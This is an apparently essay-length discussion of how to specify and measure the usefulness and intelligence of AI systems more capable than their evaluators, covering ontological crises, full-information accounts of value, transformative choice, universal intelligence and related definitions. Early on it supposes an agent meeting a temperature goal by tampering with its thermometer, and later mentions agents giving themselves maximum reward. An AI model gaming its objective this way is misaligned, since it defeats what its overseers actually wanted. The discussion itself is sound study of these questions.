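Even a complete and settled specification can lose its meaning when the system learns more about the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an AI agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include atoms at all. It can no longer tell which states of the world meet its goal. An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent changes its *ontology*, the set of things and states its model of the world contains, and its goal is no longer well defined.

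People can create the same difficulty for a system that knows more than they do. Conitzer mentions that some people care about what happens to ghosts, which puts an AI system in an awkward position once it realises that ghosts don't exist.

The programmers want the region to be warm. Defining the goal through the agent's senses, for example as a thermometer reading, would avoid the crisis because the readings stay the same when the theory changes, but the agent could then meet the goal by tampering with the thermometer. De Blanc therefore looks for a way to translate the old goal into the new ontology.

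The test case is an agent in a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The method links each new place to one or more old ones, with probabilities, so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. A computer search found these links:

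| Place in the five-place corridor | Matching place in the four-place corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

If U(i) is the value of old place i, and P(i | j) is the probability that new place j matches it, then the value of the new place is

V(j) = Σᵢ P(i | j) U(i)

The old goal gave the right-hand end a value of 1 and everywhere else 0. The formula does the same in the new corridor, so the agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

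But suppose the goal had been to stand anywhere in the right half of the corridor, so that old places 3 and 4 were each worth 1. The middle place would then be worth about ½. We can't check whether the programmers wanted that, because they didn't believe there was a middle place and so had no preference about it. The method also works only for models with a limited number of states, and large models take too much computing. De Blanc presents it as a first attempt.

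### Asking for an end without naming the means

The simplest reply to Conitzer is that we don't need to understand a solution to ask for it. A patient can want a disease gone without knowing of any treatment, and Deep Blue's programmers could ask for a win without knowing the moves. Likewise, the ants don't need to know what an antifungal is if they can ask for the colony to survive.

This reply removes the first obstacle, the lack of concepts, whenever the best outcome is a new way of achieving an old goal. It sometimes deals with an ontological crisis too. A patient in 1700 might have asked a doctor to restore the balance of the four humours, fluids that doctors believed controlled health. A modern doctor can't do that because the theory was wrong. But a request to feel well again would make as much sense now as it did then.

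Stating a goal doesn't stop people from changing their criteria when they see the result. The bus driver asked for lower blood pressure and only later realized that she also wanted to avoid dizziness. A goal can also be easier to satisfy than the person intended, just as a formal statement can fail to capture the intended meaning. If the ants asked for as few ant deaths as possible, humans could stop them from breeding until no ants were left.

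Sometimes the one giving instructions doesn't know which end to ask for. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) describes David, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and turns on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Going there would be good for him because listening to music is good in itself, whereas a medicine is good only because it leads to health. If David had never heard music, he could not have named it as an end. He could have asked to be happy, but that request is so general that whoever interpreted it would have to make almost every decision. The ants and their council are in the same position.

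### What we would want if we were fully informed

In *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1986) defines what is good for a person in three steps, and his definition could include ends the person has never thought of.

1. Start with an actual person, A.
2. Imagine that A has unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination and knows everything about A's own body, mind, history and circumstances, as well as the laws of nature. Call this improved person A+.
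3. Ask what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were about to take A's place.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie. We ask what A+ wants for A, rather than for itself, because the two have different needs. For example, A may badly need more information, while A+ has no use for it.

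Many philosophers accept that wants need a correction like this. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. We could likewise call an output useful if the people it was for would approve of it if they were fully informed.

If this definition worked, it would remove all three obstacles. A+ has the concepts for the best outcomes, has already considered every output that might change A's criteria, and can state the goal using an accurate picture of the world. However, the definition would only specify what "useful" means, and we would still have to find out what A+ would say.

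Railton thinks that people discover some of their interests by trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he sees a sign for 7-Up, buys several bottles because the brand is familiar, and recovers. After a few such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he feels ill, perhaps without knowing why. This works best when people feel the results quickly. Railton accepts that people can live normal lives without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

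A+ also might not give a definite answer. Railton argues that we often know how one new fact would change a person's desires, and that a long series of such changes might lead to A+. This assumes that the order of the facts makes no difference, which Railton calls "a big 'if'". Someone who learned about factory farming before tasting meat might end up with different desires from someone who learned about it afterwards.

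### Whether anyone could compare every possible life

Full information would have to include what it is like to live each possible life. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that this makes the approach unworkable. The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument as a choice between three kinds of advisor, each with a problem.

- An advisor that has not lived a life lacks the information that only living it can give.
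- An advisor that lives the lives one after another, remembering them all, doesn't experience them as the person would. Someone who remembers a thousand earlier loves can't find out what a first love is like.
- An advisor that forgets each life before starting the next has the right experiences, but its judgements at different times may conflict, and there is no neutral judge to settle the matter.

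Connie Rosati made two related objections in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. The first is that people may not care what their advisor wants for them. For example, to understand how blunt criticism hurts a person's friends, the advisor has to feel empathy for them. If the person has no empathy, she may not care about the advisor's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate may not care that a chocolate-loving version of herself recommends the chocolate pie. Conitzer's rule that humans should follow the ants' own concepts has a similar motivation, as does the view in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person who lives it.

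Rosati's second objection is that the advisor could not exist. Appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others requires being a different sort of person than appreciating a life of stubborn insensitivity does. An advisor that could fully appreciate both would have no personality of its own with which to prefer one of them.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He also suggests defining full information as everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. This version is easier to defend, but it brings back the obstacle the definition was supposed to remove, because an ant that knew everything an ant can know would still not know that antifungals exist.

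Other philosophers have tried to keep the stronger version. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati's first objection by counting people's ideals among their motives, so someone who lacks empathy but wishes to become kinder already has a reason to listen to a kind advisor. Gwern's summary also covers Anton Tupa's reply that an advisor could judge a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

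Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires an advisor that never makes a mistake, and that this requirement would rule out every theory of how to act. We could invent a life whose quality depended on whether some computer program ever stops, and no general method can determine whether a program stops. If we allow the advisor to be wrong sometimes, we can also allow it to have incomplete information.

 

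A reader of Gwern's post compares Alice, who spends a day with a good book, and Bob, who spends it being attacked by angry baboons. Nobody needs a perfect advisor to see that Alice's day was better. Another reader suggests that when well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, neither life is better, so the definition ranks some pairs of lives but not others. Given these replies, the definition still works for lives that differ greatly in familiar ways. But a much more capable system would probably offer unfamiliar lives, for which a rough ranking is least reliable.

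The philosopher David Enoch asks why the advisor should be informed. We replace a watch's dying battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a watch with a dying battery would be as accurate as any other. Similarly, if a person's approval is what makes something good, there seems to be no reason to prefer informed approval. Railton partly avoids this objection by saying that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus only recognises those facts. But then a doctor who knew them could use them directly, without asking what Lonnie-Plus would want.

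Zhuang argues that this works for Lonnie, because we can assume he wants to be healthy, but not for David. If what is good for David depends only on his present tastes, it can't include music he has never heard. If it depends instead on the tastes he would have with full information, it is unclear why those tastes should matter to him now, when music may mean nothing to him.

### Choices that change the person who judges

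In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a choice in which the same difficulty affects a whole way of life. You have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they would never go back. They can't explain why, because a human can't know what it is like to be a vampire. So you can't choose by comparing what the two lives would be like for you.

Paul also gives a less dramatic example. Suppose you have eaten pineapple but never durian, a strong-smelling fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. You can't choose between them at breakfast by asking which taste you prefer, because you don't yet know how good the durian will be. But you can try it and then judge, risking at most one bad breakfast, just as you can mark answers before settling on criteria.

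Trying something before deciding on it helps less when the experience changes what you care about. Paul's real-life examples are having a first child and, for someone born deaf who has built a life in the Deaf community, getting a cochlear implant. A parent who says that having a child was the right choice is judging by a parent's preferences, just as Paul's vampires judge by a vampire's.

Paul considers two ways of choosing anyway. You could rely on other people's testimony, but it is incomplete, and you still have to decide how far it applies to you. You could instead use statistics on how people generally respond to the experience, but these leave out what the life would be like for you, which is what you most wanted to know. Paul recommends asking whether you want to discover who you would become.

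That may be good advice for a person, but it doesn't tell an evaluator how to score the result. Suppose a system offers a treatment that 10% of people approve of beforehand and 95% approve of afterwards. If we count the later approval, a drug that made people pleased with everything would score very well. If we count the earlier approval, we would give too little credit to a good education, which also changes what people value. Asking fully informed people doesn't solve this, because full information might have changed them too.

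Paul's argument applies only to outputs that change people deeply and that those people value partly for what life is like afterward. A bridge or an antifungal is useful for reasons that the people who need it already have.

### Specifying a procedure

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, which specifies how an AI system should work out what people want rather than what result it should produce. The system would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

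Gwern notes that Yudkowsky's procedure sounds very similar to Railton's account, so objections to one may apply to the other. One reader points out that Railton uses a person's informed self to define what is good for that person, whereas Yudkowsky's procedure could ask informed people which ethical theory to follow. These people would not necessarily have to compare every possible life, and might choose a theory that doesn't require it.

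The procedure could in principle remove all three obstacles. Nobody has to list the best outcomes, the predictions can allow for people changing their criteria, and people who knew more would state their goals in terms of a more accurate picture of the world. But the council in Conitzer's last memoir follows much the same procedure, and its members can't agree on what the ants would want. If one faction says the ants would want to travel through space and another says they would want to stay at home, no ant can tell them which faction is right.

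An evaluator who wanted to score systems this way would have the same problem. Only a very capable system could predict what humanity would want, and people couldn't check its prediction. We could check smaller predictions, though. A system could predict what a class of students will want after a year-long course, and we could ask them afterwards. Success would give the system the kind of track record Goldman recommends to novices, but it would be weak evidence that the system could predict what people would want after far larger changes.

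Conitzer also considers *moral realism*, the view that there are facts about what is right. If it is true, a superintelligent system might discover those facts without our having to specify anything. But it might discover that the right thing to do is to fill the universe with lizards and let humanity gradually die out, which would not be useful to us even if it were right.

### Outputs that nobody could understand

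Some people deny that a system could be intelligent in ways we could never understand. They argue that a proof no other mathematician could ever follow is a failed attempt to communicate a proof rather than a superior proof. In their view, an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner with enough time, so a superintelligent system should be able to explain its work to us. We would then differ from the ants in the most important respect, because we could learn the concepts we lacked.

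Conitzer discusses a similar view, on which AI would understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as humanity could after several generations. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer doubts that we can be confident of this, and notes that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. But physicists still make reliable predictions with quantum physics, so the example also supports the view that people could contribute.

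If the view is right, it removes the first obstacle for anyone with enough time to learn, but a patient who needs treatment this week can't spend thirty years learning why it works. The other two obstacles remain. A person who learns that there are no ghosts still has to decide what to want instead, and understanding a new kind of output may lead an evaluator to change the criteria.

The view is less plausible as a definition, on which an output counts as intelligent only if people could come to understand it. An ant using this definition would have to say that curing the fungus took no intelligence, even as the colony recovered.

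## Universal intelligence: a definition without a human judge

Ants that score outputs by their own standards give no credit for an antifungal. One response is to test a system against every possible standard instead of any one evaluator's. Legg and Hutter (2007) took this approach in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part mathematically, without a human judge.

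### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, but it has to discover for itself what brings reward.

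Legg and Hutter use the example of a game where the environment tosses two coins each round and the player guesses how many will land heads. A right guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time, while zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change its guess.

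In this game the environment issues the reward by a fixed rule, just as the rules of chess determine who has won, so nobody has to judge whether a guess was good. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because, like psychologists who test animals, they couldn't assume that an agent would understand instructions. They admit that having the environment issue rewards is a simplification, since rewards for particular agents aren't built into the universe. A more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" that interpreted the state of the world and rewarded the agent. They made the goal system part of the environment because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum.

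An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where

- π is the agent and μ is an environment
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it
- the sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. For example, the expected next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

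Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best ones would score higher.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) objects that this definition measures success without distinguishing intelligent success from success that is accidental or physically extravagant. Legg and Hutter partly answer the point about accidents with another game. A stranger offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and you get each note if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who says it. A fool who says no survives by luck, but still gets a low score overall because saying no loses money in the many simpler games without a gun. Legg and Hutter don't object to extravagance, and would count a gigantic table of stored answers as intelligent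 if it performed well everywhere.

### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments, X, Y and Z, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A is perfect in X and useless elsewhere, while agent B does reasonably well in X and very well in the others.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Complexity and weight | Complexity and weight on another machine |
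|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 1 bit, 1/2 |
| Y | 0 | 0.9 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 5 bits, 1/32 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.125 + 0.1125 + 0.03125, or about 0.27, so B is slightly more intelligent.

The last column shows why this result is fragile. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs. On another machine, the complexities might be 1, 4 and 5 bits. A then scores 0.5 and B about 0.34, so A is clearly more intelligent, although both agents behave as before.

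Any two reference machines can run each other's programs through a translator, and the translator's length limits how much the complexities can differ between machines. That limit is enough for many purposes in mathematics, but it doesn't keep rankings from changing. In the example, the order reversed even though no complexity changed by more than one bit. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple.

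*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine, to show how large the effect can be.

1. Find out what AIXI does first. Suppose it presses the left button.
2. Define an environment in which pressing left first brings a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action brings a reward of 1 forever.
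3. Choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and leaves the ordinary environments to share the remaining 0.1%.

AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that doesn't start by pressing left scores at least 0.999. The new machine doesn't have to differ much from the old one in translator length, because dividing the ordinary weights by a thousand is equivalent to making every ordinary program about ten bits longer.

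The same trick can give almost any agent a high score. If most of the weight goes to an environment that permanently punishes an agent for doing anything, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

They regard these rigged machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, but the calculation has no stable solution. We could instead require each machine to have a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but somebody would have to choose the trusted machine.

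The definition still depends partly on a human judge. Nobody scores the agent's actions, but whoever chooses the reference machine decides how much each environment counts. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) also question the preference for simplicity, because they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They prefer to analyse intelligence with decision theory, which starts from a welfare function that rates each action in each possible state of the world. Somebody has to write that function, which is the same difficulty the ants had.

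Universal intelligence also doesn't measure usefulness to anyone in particular. For every environment that rewards curing a disease, there is another, only a few bits more complex, that rewards spreading it. An agent with a very high score would learn to do either, so it would be useful to whoever controlled its rewards. An agent that refused to spread disease would score lower.

Stronger agents can score higher, up to AIXI's level, which is far above any human's. But the differences between very strong agents' scores are tiny. If two agents perform differently only in one environment with a complexity of 50 bits, their scores differ by at most 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one part in a quadrillion.

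### A test that somebody could run

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To prove that an environment's complexity is 50 bits, we would have to show that no program shorter than 50 bits describes it. We could try running all the shorter programs, but some would never stop, and no general method can tell which. A program that describes the environment therefore gives us an upper limit on its complexity, but in general we can't rule out a shorter one. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be valuable even if we can only approximate it. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can't test a sequence for every possible pattern.

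In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design a practical test that would work for an ape, a person or a future machine, at any speed and any level of ability. An examiner could stop the test at any time and get a rough score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run.

"Measuring universal intelligence: Towards an anytime intelligence test" keeps the agent, the environments and the rewards, but replaces the infinite sum with an average over a finite sample of environments and limits the number of turns in each. It also replaces K with a complexity that accounts for time, which is the length of the program plus the base-2 logarithm of its longest response time. A 20-bit program whose slowest response takes 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20 + 10, or 30. With the limit on turns, this complexity is computable, and very slow environments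 become rare in the sample.

Some environments, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does, can't be used to measure intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe include only environments in which the agent can affect its reward at every point. This excludes ordinary draughts, because some positions are lost whatever the player does. They suggest awarding points for holding out longer, so that losing in 45 moves scores better than losing in 25. The defence against Walter Browne was better in this sense.

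They also disagree with Legg and Hutter about the weights. In their illustration, the 16 or so simplest environments have about 95% of the weight, so a highly intelligent agent that was careless in simple environments would score badly. They want complex environments to count for more, and propose a test that adapts its difficulty to the agent.

But a complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. An environment might contain a puzzle that appears only after the right sequence of 20 left or right turns. An agent that chose its turns at random would find the puzzle about once in a million attempts, and otherwise the environment would look simple. Difficult environments also take longer to learn. If the test stops too early, a very intelligent agent may score no better than a random one because it hasn't seen enough to work out the rules. The length of the test therefore limits how much intelligence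 it can measure, a limit the original definition doesn't have.

The test still needs a reference machine, although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the choice to matter less as the number of environments and turns grows. The test is also further from measuring usefulness, because a computer generates the environments, so nobody needs the work an agent does in them. The same is true of an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, in which people continued series of letters such as "a, d, g, j". Their scores correlated strongly with their IQs, but the results may not mean the same thing for a machine, because other researchers found that a specialised program could do reasonably well on typical IQ tests.

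### Optimisation power in bits

Legg and Hutter's agents all pursue goals that the environment sets. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, instead measures how well a system achieves its own goals. We list all the possible outcomes and count those that the system would rank at least as high as what actually happened. The fewer there are, the harder the outcome was to reach by chance. The system's *optimisation power* in bits is

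log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

A system with 20 bits of power can hit a target that a random choice would hit about once in a million times.

For example, ten different books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders. If a librarian wants them in alphabetical order and succeeds, only that one order is at least as good as the result, so the librarian has exerted about 21.8 bits of optimisation power. If two neighbouring books are swapped, ten orders are at least as good as the result, namely the alphabetical order and the nine orders with one neighbouring pair swapped. The optimisation power is then about 18.5 bits.

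The calculation requires a preference ordering, a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. If the librarian had wanted the books in order of height, perhaps half of all the arrangements would have been at least as good as the alphabetical one, so the same shelf would show only one bit of power.

This requirement led Robin Hanson to object, in a comment on the post, that without limits on possible preferences we could explain any behaviour as optimisation. If the books fell off the shelf and landed in a random order, we could say that the floor preferred exactly that order and exerted 21.8 bits of optimisation power to get it.

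Yudkowsky replies that attributing preferences to a system must help us predict it. Describing the floor's supposed preference takes as much information as describing the order in which the books landed, and it doesn't predict how they will land next time. "Alphabetical order" takes two words, and it predicts how the librarian will reshelve the books if a child mixes them up. Hanson himself thought the problem causes surprisingly little trouble in practice. It may cause more with a system whose goals are as strange to us as space travel is to ants, because we might not think of the short description that fits.

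Shane Legg raised a different objection in the same discussion, which was that a tiny target in an enormous space can be trivial to hit if the space has a simple structure. A hundred books have so many possible orders that sorting them perfectly takes about 525 bits of optimisation power, but a beginner can write a program that does it. Legg did not think such a program could reasonably be called a powerful mind.

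Yudkowsky answers that optimisation power is different from both difficulty and intelligence. To a good enough programmer, writing Deep Blue might be as easy as a school exercise, but the program would play just as well. This is a fair defence of using bits to measure a system's effect on the world. But it also means that bits alone don't measure how intelligent the system is, which is why Yudkowsky proposed dividing them by the resources used.

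Optimisation power measures usefulness only if the system's preference ordering matches ours, and Yudkowsky warns that some powerful minds would steer the future towards outcomes that are not good. We could use our own preference ordering instead, but then we would have to write it down.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Because Deep Blue's preference ordering puts a win first, its programmers could expect it to win without knowing its moves. Suppose a spectator can narrow each of Deep Blue's moves to three equally likely options. The chance of predicting all 40 moves of a game is then 1 in 3⁴⁰, or about one in 12 billion billion. But if Deep Blue is far stronger than its opponent, the spectator can still be 99% sure that it will win, because a strong player finds another plan if one fails, and so nearly all the games it might play end in a win.

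Yudkowsky contrasts this with a game of billiards. To predict where the balls will stop after a shot, we normally have to work out every collision, because the balls have no goal. We can predict the outcome of Deep Blue's game from its goal and its playing strength, without working out each move.

An evaluator can use such predictions to detect ability greater than its own. Suppose a manager thinks that each of a system's ten plans has a 50% chance of success, and nine of them succeed. If the manager's estimates were right and the plans were independent, nine or more would succeed only about 1% of the time. The system probably knew something the manager didn't. Yudkowsky notes that we will underestimate a smarter mind if its probabilities are better than ours, and that the main sign of this is results consistently better than we expected. The manager can learn this without understanding any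 of the plans, but has to be able to recognise success.

Sometimes we could recognise ability without knowing the final goal. If we found alien machinery in space with flexible cables that carried large currents without resistance at high temperatures, we could see that the cables were an excellent way of moving electricity, whatever the aliens used it for. But this works only for intermediate goals that we share, so we couldn't tell whether the whole machine was any good.

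### Intelligence relative to an evaluator

In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) reject the attempt to remove the evaluator. They argue that a claim of intelligence is meaningful only if it specifies which evaluator the system has satisfied.

The definition is modeled on the theory of pseudorandomness, in which whether something counts as random depends on the observer's abilities. Suppose Tessa tosses a coin and Obi calls heads or tails while it is in the air. If Obi has only his eyes to go on, the toss is random enough to be fair. If he has sensors and a computer fast enough to work out how the coin will land, the same toss is not random enough.

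In their definition, a *capability* is a source of acceptable answers to questions. An evaluator questions either the model or this source, without knowing which, and accepts if it thinks it has been talking to the source. The evaluator can't distinguish the model g from the capability μ if

|P(accepts g) − P(accepts μ)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number chosen in advance. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the capability is diagnosing skin diseases. A medical student accepts the true diagnoses 95% of the time and the model's 93% of the time, so the difference is 0.02 and the model passes. A dermatologist also accepts the true diagnoses 95% of the time but the model's only 60% of the time, so the same model fails.

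Murty and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to learn, so they apply this test to the method that produces the models. The learning method and the evaluator each receive their own sample answers. The method is *pseudointelligent* if, for every capability in a chosen set, it almost always produces a model that the evaluator can't distinguish from the capability itself.

So developers who put more resources into a model should also put more into its evaluator, including more examples and computing power. A copy of the model also can't establish that the model is right, because if the copy accepts every answer it would have given, a consistently wrong model gets full marks.

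This definition suits systems that are approaching a known standard, but it fails when they exceed it. If the sample answers come from human experts, a good evaluator would reject a system that gave better answers. Using perfect answers as the standard would avoid this, but somebody would have to supply examples of them.

Murty and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't consider how people use a model. An evaluator's acceptance is evidence of usefulness only if the evaluator and the users want the same things.

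### Definitions that leave out goals

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, has neither rewards nor preferences in the formula. A system's *intelligence density* is

log₂ N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in describing the other.

A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A table of 10,000 entries takes about 70,000 bits, so its density is only about 0.0002. A program that multiplies by the method taught in school stays the same length as the numbers get longer, so its density keeps rising. Choi says that such a program *knows* multiplication, while a table only memorises it. By this standard, the gigantic table of stored answers that Legg and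 Hutter would accept has almost no intelligence.

The distinction is useful, but the formula alone can't identify valuable work. A program that copies whatever we type is very short, and its outputs are as varied as our inputs, so its density also rises without limit. We have to specify which outputs would be correct before we can say that it can't multiply. Choi does require correct outputs and accepts that intelligence is always relative to a domain, such as arithmetic or chess. This works well for multiplication, but somebody has to supply the standard of correctness for a medical treatment or a research plan.

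Other recent definitions still include a goal but measure different things. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns irreversible information processing into physical work towards a goal. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) combines the ability to predict the future with "gainability", the ability to benefit from those predictions. We can check a system's predictions by waiting for the event, but to measure gainability we need to know what counts as a benefit and to whom. For example, correctly predicting which customers will believe a lie benefits a fraudster but not the customers.

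### Scales that continue past the best human

Some researchers extend the scales we already use for people instead of defining intelligence from first principles. *Measuring Above-Human Intelligence*, a talk abstract, describes setting each level of difficulty by the share of the world's population that would succeed. If each level divides that share by ten, one person in ten could do a level 1 task, one in a hundred a level 2 task, and one in a billion a level 9 task.

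*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares AI systems with the whole world's population. People who take tests aren't a representative sample of that population, so the paper starts from published questions and results, including international school tests, and uses language models to estimate how the whole world would have done. It reports that, compared with people, current AI systems are stronger in knowledge than in the other abilities measured. Such a comparison is more informative than calling a system "above human level", because the system may do better than most people and still do worse than the best.

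About eight people alive could do a level 9 task, but only one person in ten billion could do a level 10 task, so we would expect to find nobody who can. A level 12 task is one we would expect only one person in a trillion to manage. We can't check estimates above the level of the best human by testing anyone, so we have to trust whoever or whatever made them.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate each task by how much it demands of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. A language model assigns the ratings, using written descriptions of each level. A system's ability scores then depend on which demands it can meet. Unlike a chess rating or a SepaRank score, these scores don't depend on which other systems were tested, so two superhuman systems could in principle receive different scores without being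 compared directly. But somebody has to describe the levels that no human has reached, and the language model has to identify which tasks belong at those levels.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to usefulness. If tasks were ranked by how few people could do them, reciting 50,000 digits of π from memory would rank far above turning off a tap before the bath overflows. But turning off the tap is more useful, and a file on a phone does the reciter's job better. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that every list of abilities reflects a culture, partly because its authors want people to understand it. Such a list would also leave out any ability its authors had no concept of.
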